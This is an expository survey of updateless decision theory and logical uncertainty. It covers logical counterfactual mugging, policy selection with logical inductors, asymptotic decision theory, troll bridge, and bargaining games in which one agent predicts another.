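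The surgery is easy when knowledge of the digit enters the program in one place. One commenter asked what Omega would do if the fact were "0 is even", which is connected to everything the agent knows about numbers. Nesov thought the surgery would be harder but still meaningful. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 0 were odd, that the result depends on how Omega was programmed, and that no algorithm can do well against every possible Omega.

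Wei Dai offered a justification for paying that doesn't require reasoning about logically impossible worlds. If Omega predicts by altering the agent's code and running it, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or she is the altered copy. She should therefore act as if she didn't know whether the digit is even. This argument, like the one about the simulated agent in MacAskill's bomb case, works only for some methods of prediction.

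Slepnev liked another definition, prompted by a reader's comment on a later post. When the digit is odd, "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are both logically true. But one follows quickly from the agent's program, while the other can be proved only by first calculating the digit. Under this definition, Omega should go by the statement with the shorter proof. The difference in length disappears when the digit is very easy to calculate. A commenter suggested that being harder to work out than simple facts about the agent might be what makes something a logical coin.

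### How much should the agent pretend not to know?

Assume that Omega's prediction makes sense, and let *q* be the probability that the agent gave to an odd digit in some earlier state of ignorance. Judged from that state, paying is worthwhile if

$$q \times \$10{,}000 > (1-q) \times \$100,$$

which means that *q* must exceed 1/101, or just under 1%. An agent who regarded odd and even as equally likely would clear this threshold easily. An agent who had already done the calculation gives *q* a value of zero, and from there paying is a pure loss of $100.

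With an ordinary coin, the obvious earlier state to use is the one just before the toss. A digit of pi has no such moment, so there are only states in which the agent had done more or less of the mathematics. These can lead to different verdicts even if none of them includes the answer. One researcher's example uses the first digit of 2^65,536, which is 2. Omega asks for $10 if this digit is even and would have paid $9 if it were odd. Someone who knows nothing about leading digits might think odd and even equally likely and refuse, since a policy of paying would lose 50 cents on average. But by Benford's law, large numbers of this sort begin with an odd digit about 60.9% of the time. Someone who knows the law expects a policy of paying to earn $1.57 on average, so she pays. Someone who has also worked out the digit refuses.

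Whether the agent should pay also depends on how Omega picked the question. If it chose a position in pi at random and then looked up the digit, the position serves as an ordinary coin, and the argument for paying is as good as before. If Omega searched for an even digit so that it could ask for money, the agent should refuse, no matter how unsure she once was about that digit. In a 2018 discussion with Demski, a commenter considered an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and promises rewards if they are true. An agent shouldn't pay this Omega, even if she can't tell that any given statement is false.

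### Why an agent might pay

Slepnev gave the main argument for paying in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012):

1. A good decision theory should recommend whatever the agent would have committed herself to beforehand.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a program that will act in one's place.
3. Suppose an AI must write a program that will face the logical mugging. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI will receive whatever the program wins or loses.
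4. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether the program pays when asked.
5. Deciding that it pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An AI that gives the two outcomes similar probabilities should accept this bet, so it should write a program that pays.

If the AI follows a theory that refuses once it knows the digit, it will write a successor that follows a different theory. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev described this as a conflict between a "stupid" agent that can't calculate the digit and a "smart" agent that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1. The smart agent refuses, but the stupid agent wouldn't build a smart agent that refuses. Slepnev wanted the program to behave as its maker would have wanted before anyone knew the digit, but only in the mugging. If someone offers it a straight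 bet on the digit, it should do the calculation and bet on the right answer.

Slepnev thought this argument was very likely right as an answer to "what kind of AI should I write?" But Wei Dai was asking which decision theory to follow *oneself*, and Slepnev admitted that this question seemed much harder. A person whom nobody programmed, and who first learns of the game when she can already see the digit, has no programmer whose earlier wishes she could carry out.

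The argument also requires a theory that agents wouldn't want to replace in turn. In 2024 Demski noted that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT is such a theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results, for several versions of UDT, on when agents keep their properties over time.

### Why an agent might refuse

An agent who observes a coin learns which possible world she is in, but gains no reason to value the other worlds less. If she does a calculation instead, she may learn that one of those worlds never existed. In the discussion of an earlier problem by Wei Dai, one reply to Slepnev's argument was that both branches keep their value with an ordinary coin, whereas the other logical branch "doesn't exist and has zero value". On this view, an agent following UDT is right to ignore what a past coin toss reveals, but that doesn't justify ignoring what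 she learns from arithmetic.

Slepnev replied at one point that this refuted his argument, then added that it didn't. The second answer seems right, at least for the AI writing a program. Until the AI knows the digit, it can't tell which branch has zero value, so the bet is still a good one.

A second objection is that nothing singles out which state of ignorance the agent should reason from. She once didn't know the millionth digit of pi, but she also once didn't know the first, or that 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found it startling that his argument might commit an agent to bargains that benefit copies of her in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. Demski, who favours paying in general, thought it sensible to refuse when the coin is the first digit of pi. He explained the difference by considering the agent's designers, who would have had a reason to make her pay only if they didn't already know the digit. This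 gives a definite verdict in each case, but it implies that two agents with identical knowledge and goals may have to act differently because one's designers knew more.

Another worry is what the ignored branch could be. An adherent who pays when the coin is ordinary can suppose that all possible worlds exist and that she is helping the people in some of them. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* observed that there is no comparable picture for worlds where mathematics is different, and wondered whether learning a digit could count as another experience, like seeing how a coin landed. The agent would then not need impossible worlds, but she would still need a probability for seeing an odd digit, which depends on how much mathematics she takes for granted.

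### Paperclips and staples

The problem that led Slepnev to his argument was Wei Dai's, from *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). An agent that wants only paperclips wakes up and learns that Omega has used the millionth digit of pi to decide who controls the universe and what it can produce. (In this story the digit is odd, and the agent has checked it.)

| Millionth digit | Who has control | The universe can produce |
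|---|---|---|
| Odd (actual) | Paperclip maker | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staple maker | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

A staple maker arrives and asks the paperclip maker for control of the universe. It argues that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap, because a swap turns a one-half chance of 10^10 paperclips into a one-half chance of 10^20, and does the same for staples. The question is whether the paperclip maker should agree.

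Nesov first said no, arguing that agents who coordinate should use all the knowledge they share, even if they would have lacked some of it when making an earlier commitment. Both agents here know the digit. The staple maker has nothing to offer, so the paperclip maker "takes the whole pie".

Wei Dai asked him to imagine that Omega had explained the setup earlier, before the paperclip maker could calculate the digit, and had let it rewrite itself. Rewriting itself to hand over control would have looked like an excellent deal. If so, an agent following a theory that recommends keeping the universe would have abandoned that theory when given the chance.

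Nesov then redescribed the problem as a game between a winner and a loser. If the winner cooperates, it gets nothing and the loser gets 10^20. If it defects, it gets 10^10 and the loser gets nothing. While neither knows its role, both do better by planning to cooperate. Once they find out, the winner has no reason to cooperate, so the loser doesn't get the 10^20, whichever of them has won. It seemed wrong to Nesov that learning a fact should make both worse off no matter what the fact is, and he noticed the resemblance to the agent-simulates-predictor problem. He went back to his first answer for a while, then withdrew it and said he no longer knew how to make decisions in such cases. Wei Dai replied that he was similarly unsure, though he thought it was clearer what an agent should do when it can simulate its predictor.

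Other readers were willing to give up control if they could be sure that the staple maker would have done the same. One of them pointed out that this had little to do with Omega, since the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maker who discovered that the universe was better suited to staples should hand it over to any staple maker with the same decision theory. Another reader argued for cooperation using only real worlds. If there are very many universes, then the roles are reversed in about half of the ones with such a game, and a paperclip maker who cooperates here can expect staple makers to cooperate there. The same reader noted that this argument fails if the agent instead wants slips of paper saying that the millionth digit of pi is odd, because its goal then depends on the same fact that decides who wins.

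Wei Dai also had a practical case in mind. Two people building an AI together might fix the weight of each person's goals before they know how efficiently the AI could serve each set, or they might let the AI work out the weights later. If they wait, whoever turns out to be in the better position may see no reason to honour the bargain that both would have accepted at the start.

### Two types of updatelessness

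The case only partly resembles agent simulates predictor. In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski sorts cases by who benefits when an agent ignores what she has learned. In "all-upside" cases, such as agent simulates predictor, the agent who chooses is better off. In "mixed-upside" cases, she loses and some other possible version of her gains. Counterfactual mugging is the standard example, and the paperclip maker's choice has the same structure.

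A commenter preferred to say that other possible selves gain in both kinds of case. The commenter's distinction was that an agent who simulates its predictor can choose in a way that makes its present situation impossible, while an agent whom Omega asks for $100 is in that situation whatever she does. Demski agreed. On either description, MacAskill's bomb is a mixed case for the one agent in a trillion trillion who sees the bomb because the predictor made a mistake. This may be why the case divides people who agree about transparent boxes.

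In an all-upside case, the better policy is better however one weighs the possibilities, so decision theorists don't have to agree on exactly how ignorant the agent should pretend to be. They do in a mixed case, because the verdict depends on those weights. Demski wanted an agent to be ignorant enough to pay when the coin is logical but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the problem, and he saw no clear line between the two. If Omega's coin is whether some large number is prime, for example, he asked how much of its knowledge about prime numbers the agent should use.

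The 1/101 threshold (about 0.99%) shows how awkward this is. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 if a randomly chosen 100-digit number is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. About 0.43% of such numbers are prime, so an agent who knows only the length refuses. If she notices that the number is odd, the chance rises to 0.87%, and she still refuses. If she also notices that it isn't a multiple of three, the chance rises to 1.3%, and she pays. If she then tests it fully and finds it composite, she refuses again.

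A commenter tried to make the argument for paying more precise by using a proof-based agent. The agent examines only short proofs, Omega examines medium-length ones, and proving the value of the coin takes a long one. Omega rewards the agent if Omega finds a medium-length proof that she pays when the coin goes against her. The agent can quickly prove that paying yields −$100 on one side of the coin and $10,000 on the other, a total of $9,900. She could do better by refusing only if Omega would reward her anyway. But a medium-length proof that she refuses, combined with Omega's proof that she pays if the coin goes against her, would prove the value of the coin. By assumption, no proof of that length exists, so she pays.

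The commenter was not satisfied, because only the person who set up the problem knows that the coin's value is hard to prove. The agent cannot prove that there is no medium-length proof of the value, and if there is one, Omega might reward everyone. She pays without being able to work out what would happen if she refused. Demski replied that an agent who reasons with probabilities could guess from experience that a fact is hard to prove. The commenter accepted that this might be right, and Demski then raised the problem of how long the agent should think before settling on a policy.

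### The same digit every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a less comfortable version of the mixed case, in which Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each time, so a UDT agent who pays once pays forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people who paid happily at first will feel foolish, and that this will happen sooner if a digit of pi replaces the coin.

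He has a separate argument against paying forever. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in must start by taking many strange worlds seriously, and UDT keeps all of them in its expected utility calculations. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to having been born in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse Omega's offers on Earth, even though the lizards don't exist. So the claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior outweighs the benefit of paying, which is a large assumption about an agent that has to learn.

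Demski considers a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which the agent may delay taking a fact into account but can't ignore it forever. Such an agent would eventually stop paying over the same toss. Demski also wants it to learn to pay when Omega tosses a new coin each time. He doesn't fully endorse the requirement, and he imagines an opponent objecting that UDT departs from the best play in this world only for a good reason. He answers that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good, and people are still working out which prior they would endorse. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* who had helped devise the original idea described it more narrowly, as revising the prior when one becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how priors should be chosen.

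Vanessa Kosoy, who has developed a mathematical theory of agents that learn about computations, makes a similar distinction. Her agents would not keep paying in a repeated logical mugging that always reuses the same digit, but they would pay if Omega used a new digit every round or changed it periodically. She thinks this arguably removes the conflict Demski found between UDT and learning, though she has left the exact condition for further work.

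None of this settles what to do when Omega comes only once. In the 2019 exchange, Demski said that how an agent handles a single mugging is "kind of its own business", because a learner may refuse a few times before it learns to pay, and only refusing forever is clearly a mistake. Leong replied that the single mugging was the case he wanted explained.

Others have grown more doubtful that an agent should ever ignore logical facts it knows. Wei Dai wrote in 2023 that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), grants that an agent who simply wants to maximize expected value according to her prior should never update. But he expects such agents to do worse on average in complicated environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with each other.

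In a discussion with Soto, one researcher proposed ignoring observations and updating on every calculation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose in logical muggings, but the researcher doubted that these are common and thought the agent could protect itself by making commitments when it saw one coming. Soto agreed that the literal mugging is rare, but he expected bargaining between agents to produce similar situations. He also doubted that the line between observing and calculating is sharp. The agent would also have to choose its commitments before it had thought much about anything, and they might be bad.

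## Choosing a policy before finishing the calculation

An agent needs some mathematics to compare policies. If it does too much before choosing one, it takes both boxes from a slow predictor and refuses to pay when Omega's coin is a digit of pi. The main proposed fix is to do a little of the mathematics, choose a policy, and then do the rest, using the later results only as the policy allows. Abram Demski described this approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). He called it a "dirty trick" but recommended it because it handled more problems at once than any other trick he knew.

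### Logical inductors

The procedure relies on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities the longer they run. *Logical Induction* treats each probability as a price in a market. A share in "the millionth digit of pi is odd" pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Small programs trade these shares while a theorem prover runs. The prices count as reasonable if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

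If no fast program can find a pattern in the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents and stays there until the inductor has had time to calculate the digit. An inductor can also learn a pattern before it has a proof, for example that some program only returns numbers in a certain range. But these guarantees apply only in the long run, and early prices can be almost anything.

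### The procedure

Let *P<sub>n</sub>* stand for the inductor's probabilities at stage *n*, the latest stage the agent has time to reach. Demski's agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*). One of his examples is *f*(*n*) = log *n*. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that can reach stage 1,000,000 stops at about stage 20.
2. It uses these early probabilities to estimate how much each available policy would earn. A policy here is a program that takes the later probabilities *P<sub>n</sub>* as its input and returns an action.
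3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor to stage *n*, gives the result to the policy, and does what the policy returns.

In symbols, with *m* = *f*(*n*), the chosen policy is

$$\mathrm{best}_n := \underset{p \in \mathcal{P}_n}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x) \mid f(x)=m \wedge \mathrm{policy}(x)=p\big)$$

where *U* is the payoff, 𝒫<sub>*n*</sub> is the list of policies and 𝔼<sub>*m*</sub> is the expected value at stage *m*. The formula has *x* instead of *n* because *n* may be so large that the early market has not yet traded any statement about it. The early inductor therefore estimates the payoff in a problem of unknown size *x*, knowing only that *f*(*x*) = *m*.

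The agent occasionally adopts a random policy, so that it can't go on believing forever that a good policy is bad without having tried it. The list of policies also has to grow slowly, because if the agent added many untested policies at once, the one with the highest estimate would usually be one that it had overrated.

The formula uses ordinary conditional probability, as an evidential decision theorist would, rather than FDT's intervention on a diagram. The agent still doesn't pay in XOR blackmail, where evidential decision theorists are tempted to pay after receiving the letter about termites. It compares policies before any letter arrives, when the probability of termites is the same whether its policy is to pay or refuse.

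### Running it on the two problems

In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent can work out the predictor's forecast, but the predictor is too slow to simulate the agent. Suppose the predictor runs the same kind of inductor as the agent to stage 1,000, while the agent chooses its policy at stage 20 and acts at stage 1,000,000.

- **Stage 20.** The agent doesn't know the forecast. It does know that the predictor will have time to repeat the first 20 stages and see which policy came out on top. It therefore expects a full box if it adopts the policy of taking one box, and an empty box if it adopts the policy of taking both. It adopts the first.
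- **Stage 1,000.** The predictor repeats the agent's choice of policy, forecasts one box and fills box B.
- **Stage 1,000,000.** The agent can calculate the forecast and knows that the box is full. Its policy makes no use of this, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

An agent that waited until the last stage to choose would do badly even if it sometimes experimented. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains, the predictor is too weak to foresee the rare experiments, so they don't affect its forecast. The agent learns that taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more, takes both more and more often, and ends up with $1,000 a round.

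The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills box B whenever the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent will take one box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns it almost $50 more on average than always taking one box. If the predictor instead puts money in box B in proportion to that probability, each percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 and costs it $10,000, so it always takes one box.

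Whether the forecast depends on the agent's choice therefore varies with the stage of the calculation. The two are linked at stage 20, because the agent is uncertain about both and expects them to match, but they are no longer linked at stage 1,000,000. In a later addition to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski suggests that there is no single correct account of what depends on what, only a series of accounts at different levels of computing power. If he is right, adherents who are waiting for a theory of logical counterfactuals to settle which depends on which may be waiting for an answer that doesn't exist.

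With Omega's logical coin, the agent at stage 20 understands the bargain but gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so it adopts a policy of paying. By stage 1,000,000 it knows that the digit is even, and it pays the $100.

The same agent bets sensibly if someone offers it a straight bet on the digit, because the best policy at stage 20 for such a bet is to go with whatever the later calculation shows. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* pointed out that an agent that chooses its successor in this way handles both cases, which is what Slepnev had wanted from an AI's successor program.

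The method fails if the digit is so easy to calculate that the agent already knows it by stage 20, because the agent then refuses to pay. For the first digit of pi, most adherents would probably welcome that refusal. But it means that whether the agent pays depends on how quickly its inductor happens to work out the digit.

Demski's example of an agent built to plant flowers has a similar difficulty. Its designer gives it some unrelated goal and switches it on only after checking that it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them sets back the agent's goal, but less than never existing would. If the agent chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it plants the flowers. But if the designer includes facts about the agent among the agent's axioms, the agent may infer that it exists before choosing a policy, and then it has no reason to plant.

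### The price of a slower *f*

An agent that refuses to pay because the coin was too easy could have chosen earlier by using a slower-growing *f*. Taking the logarithm twice would move its choice from stage 20 to about stage 4, when it would know fewer digits but also less about everything else, including perhaps how Omega's offer works. Demski describes this as a trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

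Demski's results concern what the agent does eventually, and a slower-growing *f* can delay that behavior greatly. If *f* is a single logarithm, the agent needs to reach stage 1,000,000 before it can choose policies with the beliefs of stage 20. If *f* is a double logarithm, it needs to reach a stage whose number has more than 300,000 digits.

If *f*(*n*) = *n*, the agent finishes all its calculations before it chooses a policy. If *f* is a constant, the agent never gets better at choosing policies, however powerful it becomes. The theory doesn't specify where between these extremes *f* should be. Demski asked whether anyone could say something formal about where to stop. He wrote that he would be surprised if there were a principled answer, but also if there were nothing formal to say.

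Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings and slow predictors at the very start and deciding immediately what to do about them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognize these problems. He also thought facts don't divide neatly into those to use and those to ignore, so one should instead ask how one's action should respond to each fact.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, returned to the question in 2024 and asked why an agent shouldn't apply the method to itself, using the beliefs at stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) to decide how the beliefs at stage *f*(*n*) should choose the policy. Demski preferred to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to set aside. He thought an AI that sets aside too much could hand control to beings that its makers don't think exist, while one that sets aside too little could miss out on cooperation with agents elsewhere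 who reason as it does.

Martín Soto replied that extra levels can help in particular cases, and that he and Demski had tried some. But each new level means that an even more ignorant chooser decides first. Soto thinks no general solution is possible. Choosing too early or too late just means having learned too little or too much. To know exactly which facts to set aside, an agent would have to think about them first, and by then it would have learned them. The only exception is an agent lucky enough to start with the right beliefs.

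Soto's argument about general solutions seems sound. Demski and Soto both fall back on human judgement about what starting point is sensible, but people's judgements differ. When Omega uses whether some large number is prime as its coin flip, two adherents can run the same procedure with different versions of *f*, and one will pay while the other refuses.

### Sorting facts by what the predictor holds fixed

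The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed a different dividing line in *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), based partly on a discussion with Demski. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $1 if a hidden bit is 0, and pays her $2 if it is 1, provided she would have paid had it been 0. She may first look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. She should look before choosing a policy, because paying only when the second bit is 1 earns her 62.5 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for paying whatever it shows.

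This holds only if Omega holds the second bit fixed when working out what the agent would have done had the hidden bit been different. If Omega changes both bits, the agent should choose her policy before looking. Diffractor concludes that an agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed and choose a policy only for what the predictor varies.

That rule is better justified than an arbitrary stage number, and it explains why the verdicts on transparent boxes and the bomb depended so much on what the predictor examined. It works less well for mathematics. A logical inductor contains traders that calculate a digit of pi in many different ways, some obscure. If Omega imagines a different digit by altering only the obvious calculations, the other calculations will still give the true digit. Omega could then make different forecasts for two agents that would behave identically in reality,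 and reward only one of them. Diffractor considers this an unfair problem, and thinks that policy selection can solve hard cases of this kind but "not in a really principled way".

### Exploring predictably

Policy selection grew out of an idea in *Predictable Exploration*, which Demski had published earlier in 2017. An agent that experiments at random learns what happens when it acts unexpectedly, which misleads it in Newcomb's problem. If the agent usually takes both boxes but occasionally takes only the opaque box as an experiment, the predictor won't have foreseen this, so the box will be empty and one-boxing will look worthless. Demski wanted the agent to experiment in a way that predictors could foresee.

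Demski saw two difficulties. First, if the agent's own inductor can foresee the experiment, it knows which action is coming, and its estimates for the other actions may be meaningless. He dealt with this by letting an earlier stage of the inductor choose. An experiment can then be unpredictable at that stage but predictable to anyone who thinks for longer. Second, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates invites the other player to defect, so it learns to defect too. He dealt with this by experimenting with policies instead of actions, such as cooperating slightly more often than the agent expects the other player to. Together, the two changes amount to policy selection.

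A comment on the same post explains why proof-based agents can't do this as easily. To prove that it should stop and take one box before Omega loses track of it, such an agent needs a point in its search that is early enough for Omega to prove what the agent does, but late enough for the agent to have checked that Omega's proofs are reliable. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that such a point exists. Nesov's diagonal method needed a similar window, but he didn't prove that one existed. A logical inductor probably has one, because it can learn to trust a stronger system of axioms from that system's record without proving that the system is sound.

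### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory also uses logical inductors but has no early stage. The agent starts with a finite list of models of its situation, each of which takes an agent as input and returns what that agent would earn. It runs each model with itself as the input and discards those whose output doesn't match what it really earns. From the remaining models, it picks the one in which the best agent earns the most, and acts as that agent would.

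In agent simulates predictor, the correct model uses the same agent for both the choice and the forecast. Always taking one box earns $1,000,000 in that model, so an agent following asymptotic decision theory learns to take one box once it relies on the model, without needing to experiment. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent does not pay in counterfactual mugging. That makes the theory attractive to anyone who accepts ignoring a calculation for one's own benefit but not for the benefit of a self who never existed.

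The theory has serious gaps. It handles one decision at a time, and it needs the list of models to be finite. An infinite list could start with a model in which a button gives a reward every time, then one in which it gives one electric shock and then rewards forever, then one with two shocks first, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, some model that fits them predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. The write-up also gives a counterexample to the original theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy it considers. It proposes a weaker conjecture, but its writer suspected that this was also false.

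### Wei Dai's UDT2

Policy selection most closely resembles Wei Dai's UDT2, in which the agent also decides how long to think. When the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked what policy selection gets right that UDT2 gets wrong, Demski named no such problem. He claimed instead that policy selection's advantage was its precise definition.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski adds that the timing difference matters less than it seems, since an agent with a fixed early stage can adopt the policy of thinking longer before it really decides. But in either theory, the agent's early beliefs must be good enough for it to recognize how bad they are. Otherwise it may immediately commit to something foolish. Logical induction doesn't guarantee against this, and Demski knew of no other method that did. He had come to think that ignoring observations still made sense but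 ignoring calculations did not, although he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

### Learning from repeated problems

Another group of researchers would stop trying to say what an agent should do in a single problem, and would instead ask for an agent whose total earnings over many problems come close to those of the best strategy. Such an agent takes one box against a slow predictor that learns from its behaviour, because taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and costs about $1,000,000 in the next round. The exception is an agent that cares less than a thousandth as much about the next round as about this one.

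But an agent that takes one box just to benefit in later rounds will take both in the last round. It gets $1,001,000 if the predictor goes by past rounds and so has filled the box, but only $1,000 if the predictor has read the agent's program and left the box empty. And if the agent is sure to take both boxes in round ten, taking one box in round nine gains it nothing later, so it takes both there too, and so on back to the first round. Over ten rounds it would earn $10,000 instead of $10,000,000.

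In one discussion of this problem, a defender of the learning approach replied that the agent has to find out somehow that the predictor is accurate, perhaps by meeting many predictors. It would then learn a model in which taking one box *causes* the box to be full, so it would take one box even in the last round. The reply works if the agent has learned that model. But as long as it always takes one box, its experience fits equally well with a predictor that expects it to repeat its last choice. Under that model, it should take both boxes in the last round, when no later prediction depends on its choice. Its past success therefore doesn't determine which model it will act on in that round.

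The critic in that discussion suggested that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practising on small, randomly chosen problems, trying to do as well as possible in each one without regard to the others. It might notice that deciding early helps when someone slower is trying to predict it, and so decide early in the real problem. If it notices too late, taking both boxes is probably the best it can do. In effect, this agent learns *f* from practice. That seems more promising than fixing *f* in advance, but the agent still has to decide how to practise while it knows very little.

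### The troll bridge and other objections

Choosing a better *f* doesn't help with every problem. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent earns 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments, which leaves it with 0. An agent that crosses on purpose is safe, so it should cross. Demski, who credits the main ideas to a colleague, argues that a policy-selecting agent will eventually refuse:

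1. Suppose that by the early stage the agent has a proof that crossing earns 0.
2. Its best policy is then to stay, so if it crosses anyway, it must be experimenting.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does earn 0.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing earns 0, then crossing earns 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing earns 0.

From then on, the agent crosses only when experimenting, and each experiment confirms its belief that crossing is bad. A slower *f* only delays this, since any *f* that keeps growing will eventually reach the proof. Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money favors crossing. Demski expected that trader to go bankrupt as soon as the theorem prover showed that crossing was bad, but he had not checked the proof in detail.

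Another objection is that the agent can't reconsider its policy. Demski thought one could probably prove that it would never want to switch to another policy that runs about as fast. He didn't find this very satisfying, because he wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choices. Earlier work on agents that preserve their own design had required them to *prove* that their actions would meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to such proofs. The agents that Demski and colleagues study avoid that obstacle because they reason with probabilities.

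Choosing policies can also seem wrong in itself, because the agent ignores what it sees. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis on a causal decision theory that ranks policies, Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but argues that it is essential for dealing with predictors and an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances. Barnett assumes agents with unlimited computing power, so the question of when to stop calculating never arises. Such agents would also always have known every digit of pi, so the theory doesn't cover the logical coin.

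### Later attempts

Yudkowsky disputed that there is a trade-off in a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He wrote that an agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn a fact and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such agents can learn whatever they like. On his account, the trade-off lies in deciding beforehand which facts may affect which actions. An agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then choosing what to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned. Soto calls the question of what to update on a "free parameter" of the framework that he and Demski developed. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't specify how much the past self should have known.

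*UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts that adapts UDT to agents with limited computing power, separates observations that an agent can plan for in advance from facts that it learns only while making the plan. An agent that will see 20 binary signals has to plan for more than a million possible combinations. To compare plans, it has to estimate many quantities, and each estimate is a new fact that the plan doesn't cover. Adding those facts makes the plan larger and requires more estimates. *UDT1.01* therefore lets the agent act on such facts as they come up, but requires that it never do worse than it would by ignoring them and following a plan fixed in advance. The resulting algorithm needs strong assumptions, and its inventor could not make it work with a logical inductor.

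*Open-minded updatelessness* describes two properties one might want in an agent that revises its prior as new possibilities occur to it: its behaviour is the best available as judged in advance, and other agents can't exploit it by choosing what to bring to its attention. In general, no agent can have both. This result matters most when the other party is an agent that is also deciding when to stop thinking, rather than a fixed predictor like Omega.

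## When each side can predict the other: bargaining and early commitment

Cases are harder when both parties want something and each can partly predict the other, because both are then choosing policies. Drescher's slow predictor has nothing to gain from its forecast, and although a blackmailer gains from hers, in the mechanical case only she makes predictions.

### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that they credit to Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since $1 is better than nothing. She writes 9 and the agent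 writes 1. (She stops at 9 because an agent facing a 10 gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0.)

The agent does badly here for the same reason as against Drescher's predictor. It treats what it has calculated about the other party as settled, and the other party can foresee this. Unlike the predictor, the human profits from it, getting $4 more than she would from an even split.

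*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to one in which each player writes 1 or 2 and the total can't exceed 3. Commenters pointed out that this is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One commenter observed that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best choice depends on what the other player does, and a player who is sure the other will write 2 should write 1.

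The human's opponent doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose that in the small game the agent forecasts her number correctly with probability *p* and gives the best reply to its forecast. Writing 2 earns her 2*p* dollars on average, while writing 1 earns her $1 for certain, so she should write 2 whenever *p* is above one half.

### Should the agent take the dollar?

Nesov compared Drescher's predictor to a rock, and someone who sees the human the same way will say the agent should write 1. On this view, her 9 is a fixed part of the situation, and $1 is the most anyone could get from it. A commenter on the small game added that the agent isn't really losing, since it ends up better off than before it played.

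The case for refusing is that she may have written 9 only because she expected the agent to give way. Suppose a fraction *r* of humans write 9 against everyone, while the rest would write 5 against an agent that always writes 5. An agent that gives the best reply gets $1 against each of them. An agent that always writes 5 averages (1 − *r*) × $5, which is more than $1 if *r* is below 80%.

In the story as told, her number probably doesn't depend on the agent's policy at all. She admits she doesn't quite know how UDT works, and infers from its predictive power alone that it will give way. She would have inferred the same about an equally powerful agent that refuses, and she and that agent would both have left with nothing. One commenter asked why the agent doesn't rewrite itself to write 9 every time, but this helps only if she finds out. An adherent who favours refusing therefore needs a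 version of the story with a better-informed human, whose expectations would have been different if agents of this type behaved differently.

Yudkowsky favours refusing unfair demands some of the time. If someone demands $6 out of $10 when he considers $5 fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then averages just under 6 × 5/6 = $5 and gains nothing by demanding more. In the number game, the agent would write 1 against a 9 slightly less than five times in nine. The human would average just under $5 and the agent about 56 cents, so making the demand unprofitable costs the agent about 44 cents a game compared with always writing 1. Yudkowsky was especially suspicious of any argument that the agent with less computing power should do better.

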